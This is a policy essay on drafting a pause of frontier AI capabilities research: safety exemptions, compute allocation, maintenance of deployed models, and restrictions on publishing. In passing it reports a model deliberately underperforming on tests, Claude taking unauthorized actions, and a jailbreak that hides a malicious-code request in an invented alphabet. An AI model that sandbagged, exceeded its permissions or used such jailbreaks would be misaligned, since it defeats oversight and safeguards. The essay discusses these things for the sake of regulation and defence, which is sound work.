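When an alignment team trains a model to do what users intend and to refuse harmful requests, the model also becomes more capable immediately, because a model that follows instructions better is a better assistant. In research published in 2022, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on people's ratings of their answers. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original model, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used much the same method to make ChatGPT. A drafter of the pause could exempt the experiments and forbid the developer to use the resulting model for anything else, but then customers would be left with the less safe model.

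A developer could use some safety tests to train its next model. Testing whether a model could break into a well-protected network or do AI research on its own requires a set of tasks and a program that scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning requires the same two things. The testers may also have to improve the model in order to measure it. A model that deliberately underperforms will get a misleadingly low score, and the AI Futures Project suggests detecting this by training the model on AI research tasks. If that training brings out the hidden ability, the testers end up with a better research agent. An order could require them to delete the trained copy and keep the tasks away from the staff who train models.

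The last team wants agents to do alignment research. Anthropic's agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and interpreted the results, and they outperformed two human researchers on the problem of supervising a stronger model. A developer could change the scoring rule so that the same agents look for cheaper ways to train models, and could also train better research agents on the records of their work. This project probably has the largest potential capability gain of the four, and it is also the one some supporters of restraint most want to protect. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours significant efforts to slow capabilities but argues that technical safety work is still well worth doing, especially work on making automated alignment researchers safe.

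### Policing the line

One approach is for the company to classify each of its projects, using both AI and people, and for an outside auditor to check the result. Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly, including safety work with any capability benefit. Under that definition, the alignment team would lose its exemption, and the team running agents probably would too. The company might also publish a report every two weeks describing about 30 exempt projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If the draws are independent, a project that takes 5% of the exempt compute has a 79% chance of appearing in any one report, and a project that takes 1% has a 26% chance. A small project that ran all year would almost certainly appear at some point, but a reader would still have to recognise from the description that it was capabilities research.

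Under a strict definition, useful safety research loses its exemption. The alignment team would then have to compete for compute with colleagues whose work improves model capabilities more profitably if the cap were 15%, or stop work if it were zero. A looser definition is easier to abuse, and Larsen and Dean count misclassification among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because people can misclassify work without intending to deceive.

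The AI Futures Project would avoid most of this sorting by making developers publish the work. Each would have to use a minimum share of its compute for open safety research or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would bear the full expense but share the benefit with all its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5%, which the group considers low enough to be tolerable even if developers effectively used all of it for capabilities. Results and code would be public by default, apart from agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would see the full records and ensure that any capability progress was made public. Once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capability progress, the minimum would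 rise to perhaps 25%.

Publication can make safety research less useful. A developer that doesn't want its best methods to leak may run its safety experiments on older code, and the findings may then not apply to its frontier models. Some work is also better kept private. If the testing team published its tasks, any developer could train on them, and a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might be dangerous to publish. Foreign developers could also read whatever was published. A government that also restricted the publication of capability advances would have to decide which rule applied to a paper that contained both safety research and a capability advance.

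As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests letting developers keep the work private while auditors estimate the spillover, meaning how much a developer would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the minimum share. The group assumes in its forecasts that a fifth of the effort spills over, so a 25% minimum would produce spillover equal to 5% of a developer's compute. If auditors found that two-fifths spilled over, the government could halve the minimum to 12.5% to keep the spillover at 5%.

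These estimates would be difficult to make, and companies could easily dispute them. Auditors would have to estimate an idea's value in a model that nobody has built, and the people best placed to help them would work for a company that wants a low figure. Few auditors shown OpenAI's early experiments with human ratings would have predicted ChatGPT. Still, estimates suit mixed research better than a yes-or-no classification, because an auditor doesn't have to declare a project wholly safe or wholly dangerous.

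### Where the extra compute would come from

A 25% minimum would require Anthropic to more than quadruple safety's share of its research compute, which was about 6% in the week the company measured. Voluntary promises have a poor record. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it dissolved the team responsible within a year. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies agreed to a White House accord on monitoring the capabilities and alignment of their models. As Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and does not settle who should give it up.

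Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that second choice. Extra safety compute can come from customers, who then get less service, or from capabilities research, which slows. The model follows one company through the 18 months between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The company's compute doubles every six months. At the start, 50% goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

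In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control. Its probability, *P*, depends on the total hazard, *H*, that builds up over the 18 months:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

Hazard grows as models become more capable, and safety knowledge reduces all the hazard still to come. The company gains that knowledge at a rate proportional to:

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute, so almost tripling safety research's share of compute, from 5% to 14.8%, speeds up learning by only about 36%. In the main results, a regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received during the period.

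| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Safety research stays at 5% | 75% |
| Safety research gets 14.8% throughout, taken from customers | 58% |
| Safety research gets most of its extra compute early, taken from customers | 51% |
| As above, with cuts to capabilities research if customers cannot use the compute it later frees | 50% |

The best plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% about halfway to the final level of capability. Spending early helps because the knowledge gained protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less from the diverted compute while models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. If the original probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. The total hazard falls by just under half in both cases.

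Slowing capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will eventually free. Gan finds that customers should fund the extra safety work if they could use those chips as soon as the research was finished. Capabilities research should also contribute if they could not, or if it initially takes more than about 64% of a company's compute. Anthropic's stock-market filing indicates that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the money there should come from capabilities research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be below 64%.

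Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that figure to 40%. The probabilities are therefore not forecasts, and the benefit of a pause is an assumption. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a variant where the danger continues, a fixed safety share within the same limit on customers' losses leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

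The most useful result for drafting an exemption concerns spillover, meaning safety work that also advances capabilities. Gan compared 13 versions of how safety research might work and asked how much a regulator would lose by choosing fixed shares without knowing which was true. If freed chips go straight to customers, not knowing raises the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether spillover occurs would eliminate that loss, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. This is a good argument for paying auditors to estimate spillover, though Gan assumes the regulator learns the answer perfectly and for free.

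### Whether safety research would stall

Opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that it would damage the safety research it was supposed to help. Researchers learn by observing what a model does wrong, trying a correction and checking the result. A pause would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which the opponents thought developers could already align fairly well. The opponents pointed out that alignment researchers had worked mostly on theory and small experiments before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and thought this work had achieved very little. They also expected officials to vet safety projects for capability gains, which would slow the projects.

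*The Checklist*, an earlier plan for safety work at Anthropic, warns that this work depends largely on access to frontier technology. Anthropic has also argued against pausing alone, writing in a policy quoted by Futurism that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The paused developer's safety research would then apply to models that the rest of the industry had surpassed.

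A binding pause with an exemption would avoid part of this problem. Safety researchers could keep using the newest models, and their work would go out of date only if developers outside the order built more advanced ones. As Amodei argues, there is also far more to study now than in 2023. Researchers can use current models to investigate some problems of future ones. In Anthropic's experiment on supervision, for example, a weak model stood in for people overseeing an AI more capable than themselves.

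That experiment also supports the opponents, because its result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Some failures may appear only in models that nobody could build during a pause, so the objection becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts. A drafter could let a developer train an occasional stronger model solely for safety research, but that would create the kind of model the order was meant to prevent. The worry about officials vetting projects is easier to address, because compulsory publication would let researchers start work without asking anyone to classify it first.

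### Moving people as well as chips

A halt to capabilities research would also free skilled staff, and Anthropic has already reassigned some of its employees. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers joined teams working on security, reliability and privacy. Pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. The moves started in April, according to Fortune (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

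Anthropic announced another transfer in November, when it delayed pretraining its next model. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that more than 100 technical employees moved from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other safety projects. IFP wants government to be ready to encourage such transfers, and wants some of the transferred staff to work on strengthening society's defences.

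Security work is the easiest to exempt, because stopping thieves from copying a model doesn't make the model more capable. Alignment work by former pretraining staff is harder to judge. They know how to run large experiments, which alignment research needs. But they will also notice ways to improve the next model, and no order can stop them from remembering those ideas when they return to pretraining.

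A government could copy Anthropic's return criteria and keep a team off capabilities research until the team had fixed a specified problem. Someone other than the company would need to decide when the team had succeeded, and the number of people transferred would be a poor substitute for that judgement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that companies should use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place, and that these still seemed to be missing.

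## Keeping deployed models running

A pause order must also specify what developers may do to models already in use. More than a billion people use AI, and most proposals would let developers keep serving them, much as oil companies kept producing from existing wells during the 2010 drilling halt. But deployed models need upkeep because attackers find new ways past their safeguards, their knowledge goes out of date, and customers want changes. Some of this upkeep also makes models more capable, and a developer that could not train a successor would have good reason to do as much of that work as the order allowed.

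### Sorting the work

A drafter could sort the work as follows, roughly from the smallest gain in capability to the largest.

| Activity | What changes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the model | Nothing | Allowed |
| Fixing bugs and security holes in the software around it | Ordinary software | Allowed |
| Retraining a misuse filter | A separate model | Allowed |
| Training the model itself to resist an attack | Its parameters, slightly | Allowed after notice |
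| Refreshing its knowledge | Searchable documents, or its parameters | Allowed for documents, after notice for parameters |
| Fine-tuning for a customer | A copy of the model | Allowed after notice, up to a compute limit |
| Making it cheaper to run | The cost of each answer | Allowed after notice |
| New tools and longer working time for agents | How much the same model can do | Allowed after notice, but forbidden if agents design the changes |
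| Further reinforcement learning | Its general ability | Forbidden |

The developer can do the first three freely because they do not change the model's abilities. A misuse filter, for example, is a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests and answers, and blocks the dangerous ones. Adding recent documents for a model to search also does not change its parameters.

When a developer changes a deployed model's parameters, it should notify the regulator and supply test results from before and after the change, because the stated purpose of a change isn't enough to show what else it altered. Requiring approval would guard better against abuse, but a security hole would stay open while officials deliberated. In an emergency, the developer could install the fix first and send the results a few days later.

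Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. A law firm might want a copy that drafts contracts in its own style, for example. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for new models. That would rule out the 5 per cent of extra training in the earlier example, which takes 6 × 10²³ operations. The agreement would allow up to 10²² operations without approval, enough to fine-tune a 100-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens, far more than a law firm needs.

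These limits would have to apply to the total of a model's further training, and the essay *Keep the Future Human* would also count the computation used to prepare the data. A developer could file one notice for its whole fine-tuning service instead of one per customer, but it should not be allowed to use customers' copies itself.

### How much a finished model can still gain

The case for forbidding further reinforcement learning is that it can add a lot of ability without new pretraining, as it did with o1 and o3. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI also built the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, so for 18 months its gains came from later training alone. Cursor, which makes coding software, built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes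 the newer model as a substantial improvement. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports an average cost of $0.44 per coding task with Composer 2.5, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

Developers can also improve a model's harness, the software that turns it into an agent, which includes its instructions, tools and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% with a harness that kept the model's private reasoning between moves and summarised long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

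These results overstate what a developer could gain during a pause, because OpenAI already used both settings in its products. *Harness-Zero* (2026) gives a better idea of what new design work can add. An optimised harness raised the average score of two recent models on three benchmarks from 68.6 to 78.1. The gains were uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 16 points on a chemistry test and one on spreadsheets, but lost almost two on a test of using apps.

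A better harness might let a model solve new problems, or only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models many attempts at each task. On questions that require searching several documents, an 8-billion-parameter model with an improved harness beat a 32-billion-parameter model on single attempts. With 128 attempts at each hard question, the smaller model solved 71% of them with its original harness and 71% to 73% with the improved ones, while the larger model solved 78%.

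There were exceptions. For one question, the original harness kept repeating the same search and never found the page it needed. With the improved harness, the model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts.

Similarly, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning contributes more directly to success on a single attempt, while the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts depends more on pretraining. A freeze on pretraining might therefore hold back progress on the hardest problems, but a developer could still make its models much more reliable on the rest. That would matter a great deal for research agents. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes finishes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. Raising its per-step accuracy to 99% increases that to about 61%.

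Agents also perform better when they are allowed to work longer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that using 100 times more compute to run a model achieves the same gain as using 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning. If an order banned the training but didn't limit working time, developers would still have a powerful way to improve their agents. They would have to pay for the extra compute every time an agent ran, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of capability falls fast.

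### How maintenance turns into improvement

Customers' conversations can become training data within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this. It serves a version of its model, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts the parameters, tests the result and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but a developer could run the cycle more than 30 times a week, too often for a regulator to examine each new version.

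The AI Futures Project's proposed ban on training on customer data would stop this cycle. The ban would also cover anything else that developers retain from serving customers. Larsen and Dean propose that developers record whether each customer exchange is used in training. They would count text that a developer paraphrases before training on it, which closes an obvious loophole.

The group's ban on buying AI-generated data would be harder to enforce, because developers also buy examples from human experts, who might secretly use a chatbot to write them. The customer-data rule needs an exception, because read literally it would stop developers from training a misuse filter on a conversation in which somebody used a new attack. The order could let developers use such conversations, but only to repair safeguards.

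More efficient serving creates a different problem by freeing chips that could be used for research. In Larsen and Dean's example of a capped developer, serving customers takes 51% of compute. If engineers halved the compute needed for each answer and demand stayed the same, they would free about 25% of the developer's compute, more than the 20% allowed for capabilities research. A compute cap would keep those chips out of research, but a freeze on training runs alone would not. The developer's notice should therefore state how much compute the change will free.

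A developer can make a model cheaper to run by storing its parameters with fewer digits. It can also train a smaller model on the larger one's output, which is called distillation. Distillation creates a new model, so the order should treat it as training.

New tools are the hardest case. Banning them would stop a lot of ordinary product work, and customers could still write their own software around the model. But agents can now design tools too. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a loop in which a model examines records of its failures, proposes changes to its own harness and keeps the ones that pass a test. This is AI-driven AI research even though no parameter changes, and an order that covered only training would not apply to it. Under the suggested rule, people could therefore design new tools after giving notice, but agents could not run this kind of search.

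### Anthropic's release halt

In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters described above. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to the passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The release pause is separate from the six-week delay to pretraining and has no announced end date. Anthropic had also limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Rojas reports that existing Claude models stayed on sale, including two released three weeks earlier.

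If a pause order had banned all training at that point, Anthropic could not have retrained the filters to meet its own standard, and the safeguards on models already in use would have fallen behind attackers' methods. The order should therefore explicitly exempt filters and define them by their use, as models that only block, flag or pass a request or answer. Otherwise a developer could train a powerful general model and call it a filter.

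The order would also have to specify whether a developer could release a model it had finished before the pause. Releasing it would involve no new research, but customers would get a more capable model, and some would use it for their own AI research. Preventing this would require a separate rule on releases.

### A worked example of a patch

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In this one, the user writes a request for malicious code in an invented alphabet, and the filter doesn't recognise it. The model has 100 billion parameters and the filter has 8 billion. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

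The developer uses the model to generate 200,000 practice conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Half are attacks, and half are harmless requests that look similar. The developer trains the filter on all of them three times. Some attacks still get through, so it also trains the model once on half of the conversations.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the conversations | 2 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10⁸) | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
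| Retrain the filter | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁸) | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Train the model | 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10⁸) | 6 × 10¹⁹ |

The whole patch would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so at that rate the patch would take a little over two hours. Larsen and Dean normally count data generation as capabilities research, so the exemption would also have to cover generating the practice conversations.

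An auditor then compares the old and new versions on tasks the developer has never seen. Both versions must use the same harness and working time, because the ARC results show how much these can change a score.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks that succeed | 62% | 3% |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| General tasks solved, including AI research tasks | 70.0% | 70.4% |

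The patch worked, and the general score barely changed. If there were 2,000 general tasks and the two versions had different results on about 200, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a loss of 1.0 points to a gain of 1.8. The patch would therefore be allowed under an order that permitted gains of up to 2 points. With only 200 tasks, the interval would be about three times as wide, and the auditor could not rule out a substantial gain. The auditor should also give each version many attempts at the hardest tasks, to check whether the patched version can solve problems that the original could not.

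A regulator could convert the 2-point limit into compute to make it easier to compare with the order's other limits. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposes measuring an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

Small gains can also add up. If a developer installed a patch every week and each one really added 0.4 points, the model would gain about 21 points in a year without ever failing the test. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with the model as it was on the day the pause began.

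## Restricting publication of research results produced by AI

A pause that stops a developer from using a new training method could still let it publish the method. Developers outside the pause could then train better models on the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, if training a model takes 10²⁴ operations today, training an equally capable one four years from now would take about 1.2 × 10²². Sixteen H100 chips would need two years to train the first model and about nine days to train the second.

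Many of these methods spread through open research. Barnett traced the origins of 17 pretraining improvements in DeepSeek-V3 and found that only five came from DeepSeek. The outside share may be higher, because developers tend to cite their own work.

A developer that halts capabilities research will soon have few new methods to publish, so a publication rule would mainly affect methods it found before the halt and useful discoveries from its exempt work.

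### How a method gets out

| Channel | What an outsider gets | What an order could do |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and talks | An explanation to turn into code | Require review first, within the limits of free-speech law |
| Code | A method that is ready to run | Much the same |
| Model parameters | A finished model to run, study and train further | Forbid release |
| Staff who change jobs | Methods they remember, and knowledge of what failed | Very little |
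| Deals between companies | Any of the above, in private | Forbid transfers to developers outside the pause |

Research results that spread through staff are the hardest to contain. California, home to most US frontier developers, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) suggests adapting the methods the US government uses to try to keep intelligence and military personnel from defecting. Unlike those personnel, however, most AI researchers did not agree to secrecy when they took their jobs.

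An algorithmic secret can also be very small. If researchers found that a model learns more when the hardest documents come last, a paper announcing the finding would reveal the method. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) accepts that such secrets are hard to secure. Scher expects tighter secrecy to delay other developers at first, perhaps leaving them with open methods several months behind the frontier, but doesn't expect it to give lasting assurance that they have stopped advancing.

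### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- ways to train AI across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or to evade the compute limits
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- better AI chips and better ways to make them

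Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. An international technical body would divide restricted research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and banned work. The body could later move the boundary between the two. Countries could not assist banned research in any way. Under the draft, teaching and publishing would count as assistance, so the same rule would cover a professor who taught a banned method to graduate students and a company that posted it online. Each country would set its own penalties and create a secure way for people to report banned discoveries they made by accident.

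Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research, but think a limit on compute would fail without it. They hope to keep the ban narrow, though they concede it may have to be fairly broad within AI.

For controlled work, Scher suggests that researchers submit their results for review before publication, perhaps with automated screening to save time. Some computer scientists develop their code in public from the start, and they would have to change how they work, because otherwise the method would be public before anyone reviewed the paper.

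### Secrecy law in the United States

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret on national security grounds, which may prevent the inventor from publishing or even using the invention. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022. But the Act applies only to patent applications, and a developer can keep a training method as a trade secret instead. The Act covers even less AI-driven research, because a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor. A company whose agents found a method with too little human help could not patent it, so it would have no reason to file an application that the government could order kept secret.

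The Atomic Energy Act is much stricter, because it makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". *AI “Born Secret”?*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, argues that the Act may well apply to AI models that give out nuclear information. That would restrict a model's answers but not papers on how to train it, so Congress would need to pass a similar law for AI methods. Ordinary classification would not be enough, because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

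Export controls already cover some private technology but exclude anything published. A developer might need a licence to explain a method to one foreign engineer but not to post it online. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the parameters of the largest closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models, and the department abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. Commerce could remove the exclusion for published work, but that would restrict speech directly.

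### Free speech

US courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that to classify AI research, the government would have to meet a test from that case by showing that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

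The government passed that test once in a lower court. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. According to the ruling, reprinted by Issues in Internet Law, the government argued that it could censor even public information if someone combined it in a way that threatened such damage. A district judge blocked the article in *United States v. Progressive*. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court could rule. The government's argument about combining public information would be useful against research agents, which can read thousands of public papers and combine their methods.

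In a case about computer code, by contrast, courts ruled against the government. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without the export licence that the government required. A district court held in 1996 that source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals court agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Neither *Progressive* nor *Bernstein* therefore binds other courts.

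A ban on publishing a new training method would probably fail the Pentagon Papers test. A method that makes training 20% cheaper harms nobody until another developer uses it to build a model and that model does damage. Mark and Scher think the government would need hard evidence of the danger, as it had for the hydrogen bomb. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers discuss with one another, but probably not model parameters, which are instructions to a machine. A ban on releasing parameters would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on papers. Papers written with AI would still be protected, because the people who publish and read them have First Amendment rights.

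Courts are more tolerant of licensing systems that have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and that put the burden of proof on the government. A rule could give reviewers 30 days to object and let the paper appear unless the government went to court. Even with these safeguards, a court might strike down a rule it saw as outright censorship.

### Asking scientists to withhold results

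Governments and colleagues can also ask scientists not to publish, which has sometimes worked very well. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard withheld a paper indicating that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. A competing AI developer would be less likely to stay wrong for long, since it can often test an idea on a small model with little compute.

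In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the detailed methods and mutations, in case somebody used them to start a pandemic. The board could not enforce its request, although the US government had helped fund the research.

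The plan depended on getting the missing details to people who needed them, such as scientists watching wild viruses for dangerous mutations, but nobody had a system for doing this. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The advisory board saw revised papers in March and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June. The researchers also agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days, but the suspension lasted about a year.

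The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court later set the ruling aside without deciding whether the requirement was valid.

A similar dispute over AI-produced results began in 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all three companies complied. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026) relays a Reuters report that they all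 did, Anthropic from October and Google from November.

The NSA, which breaks codes for the US government, is now considering broader rules. It might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and insist on seeing major code-breaking discoveries first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the rules might also limit how far commercial AI users can search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory.

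Security clearances would avoid part of the free-speech problem because people who accept them usually agree to let the government review what they publish. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer in 1980. But one of Reuters' sources warned that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own discoveries.

Partial secrecy has already caused confusion. The NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption quickly, while a separate government statement the same day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic then issued a joint statement after consulting the government on what to disclose. According to 杨, they also warned that delaying legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the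 same discoveries. By one estimate Chinese models are only 90 days behind, and Anthropic had already paused this work for nearly two months.

Secrecy about an encryption flaw can end once people have switched to stronger encryption, but no similar fix would make it safe to publish a better training method. The government would have to withhold the method until the pause ended or somebody else found it.

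### General mathematics or an AI advance?

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas.

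An order against publishing "research results produced by AI" would cover this paper, although spanning trees play almost no part in training language models. A company could also try to evade the order by having people rewrite the result. Khanna and colleagues verified and simplified the model's work, so even an honest author might find it hard to say who produced the paper.

Some results that look equally mathematical do help to train AI. Training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, made one such operation 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It also found a way to multiply certain small matrices in one fewer step than the best previously known method.

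A drafter should therefore define the forbidden results by their effect on AI, as the MIRI draft does. Its wording would allow the spanning tree paper, and a 1% saving would probably be too small to count. It would also allow the encryption discoveries unless they helped to build better AI, so a government that wanted to keep them secret would need a separate rule.

Reviewers would still have to predict what a result will lead to, which Scher calls inherently difficult. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages. A reviewer might have approved the paper as work on a particular application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

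### Secrecy and the paused companies

IFP wants developers to publish more about how far they have automated AI research and what risks this brings, and wants Congress to require some of this disclosure. It warns that a company whose internal models are far better than its public ones could gain too much economic power, or a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. A publication ban could increase this risk, because the paused companies would keep their unpublished methods while universities and smaller competitors would lose a way to catch up. Outside scientists would also find it harder to check whether the pause was justified.

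However, IFP also recommends better protection against the theft of model parameters. A government could pursue both openness and security by making companies disclose how much research AI does and how quickly models improve, while letting them withhold the methods. This would not always keep sensitive information private, since perplexity figures can help competitors and compulsory safety papers can contain capability advances.

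The case for secrecy is strongest for the paused companies' best training methods and model parameters. But these companies already keep most of them secret for commercial reasons, so an order would change little unless a company wanted to sell or release them. A ban that included university research would block far more of the methods that developers outside the pause now get for free. It would only delay those developers, though, because many such methods take little compute to discover, as Barnett found. It would also restrict the speech that courts protect most strongly.

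The order could require the paused companies to deposit withheld results with the regulator and publish them when the pause ends, so that they don't keep their advantage indefinitely. Every developer would then receive all the new methods at once, just as large training runs resumed.

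## How long the pause lasts

A developer would plan differently for a halt that ends on a known date than for one that ends when a new agency is ready. The longer a halt lasts, the more chips and untested ideas accumulate. Critics worry that this backlog would make AI advance dangerously fast once research resumed.

### Ways to set the term

A pause with a fixed term is probably the easiest kind to pass into law. The Future of Life Institute asked for six months in its 2023 open letter. Under a fixed-term order, a developer would keep its research staff, keep ordering chips and prepare its next training run for the day the order expired. It would have little reason to do extra safety research, since the pause would end on the same day whatever the research found. Supporters who wanted to extend the pause would have to win a second vote.

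A renewable term lets officials extend the halt, perhaps six months at a time. If the halt expires unless officials renew it, a developer needs to block only one renewal to end it, and would lobby hardest just before each deadline. If the halt continues until someone ends it, its supporters don't have to act to keep it in place. Renewals can also become routine. Congress banned new oil and gas leasing off part of California in a 1981 spending bill, then renewed the ban every year and extended it to most of the US coast. It let the ban lapse in 2008, after fuel prices reached a record.

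The Sanders–Casar pause would instead last until a new department had its staff and rules, and Khanna's ban until safeguards existed and an agency approved. Companies often resist new regulators, but these developers would want Congress to fund the agency quickly and might accept almost any rules that let them restart. People who wanted a permanent halt would benefit from delay and might not have to do much to cause it. From January 2017 to March 2022, for example, the board that hears federal employees' appeals had too few members to decide cases.

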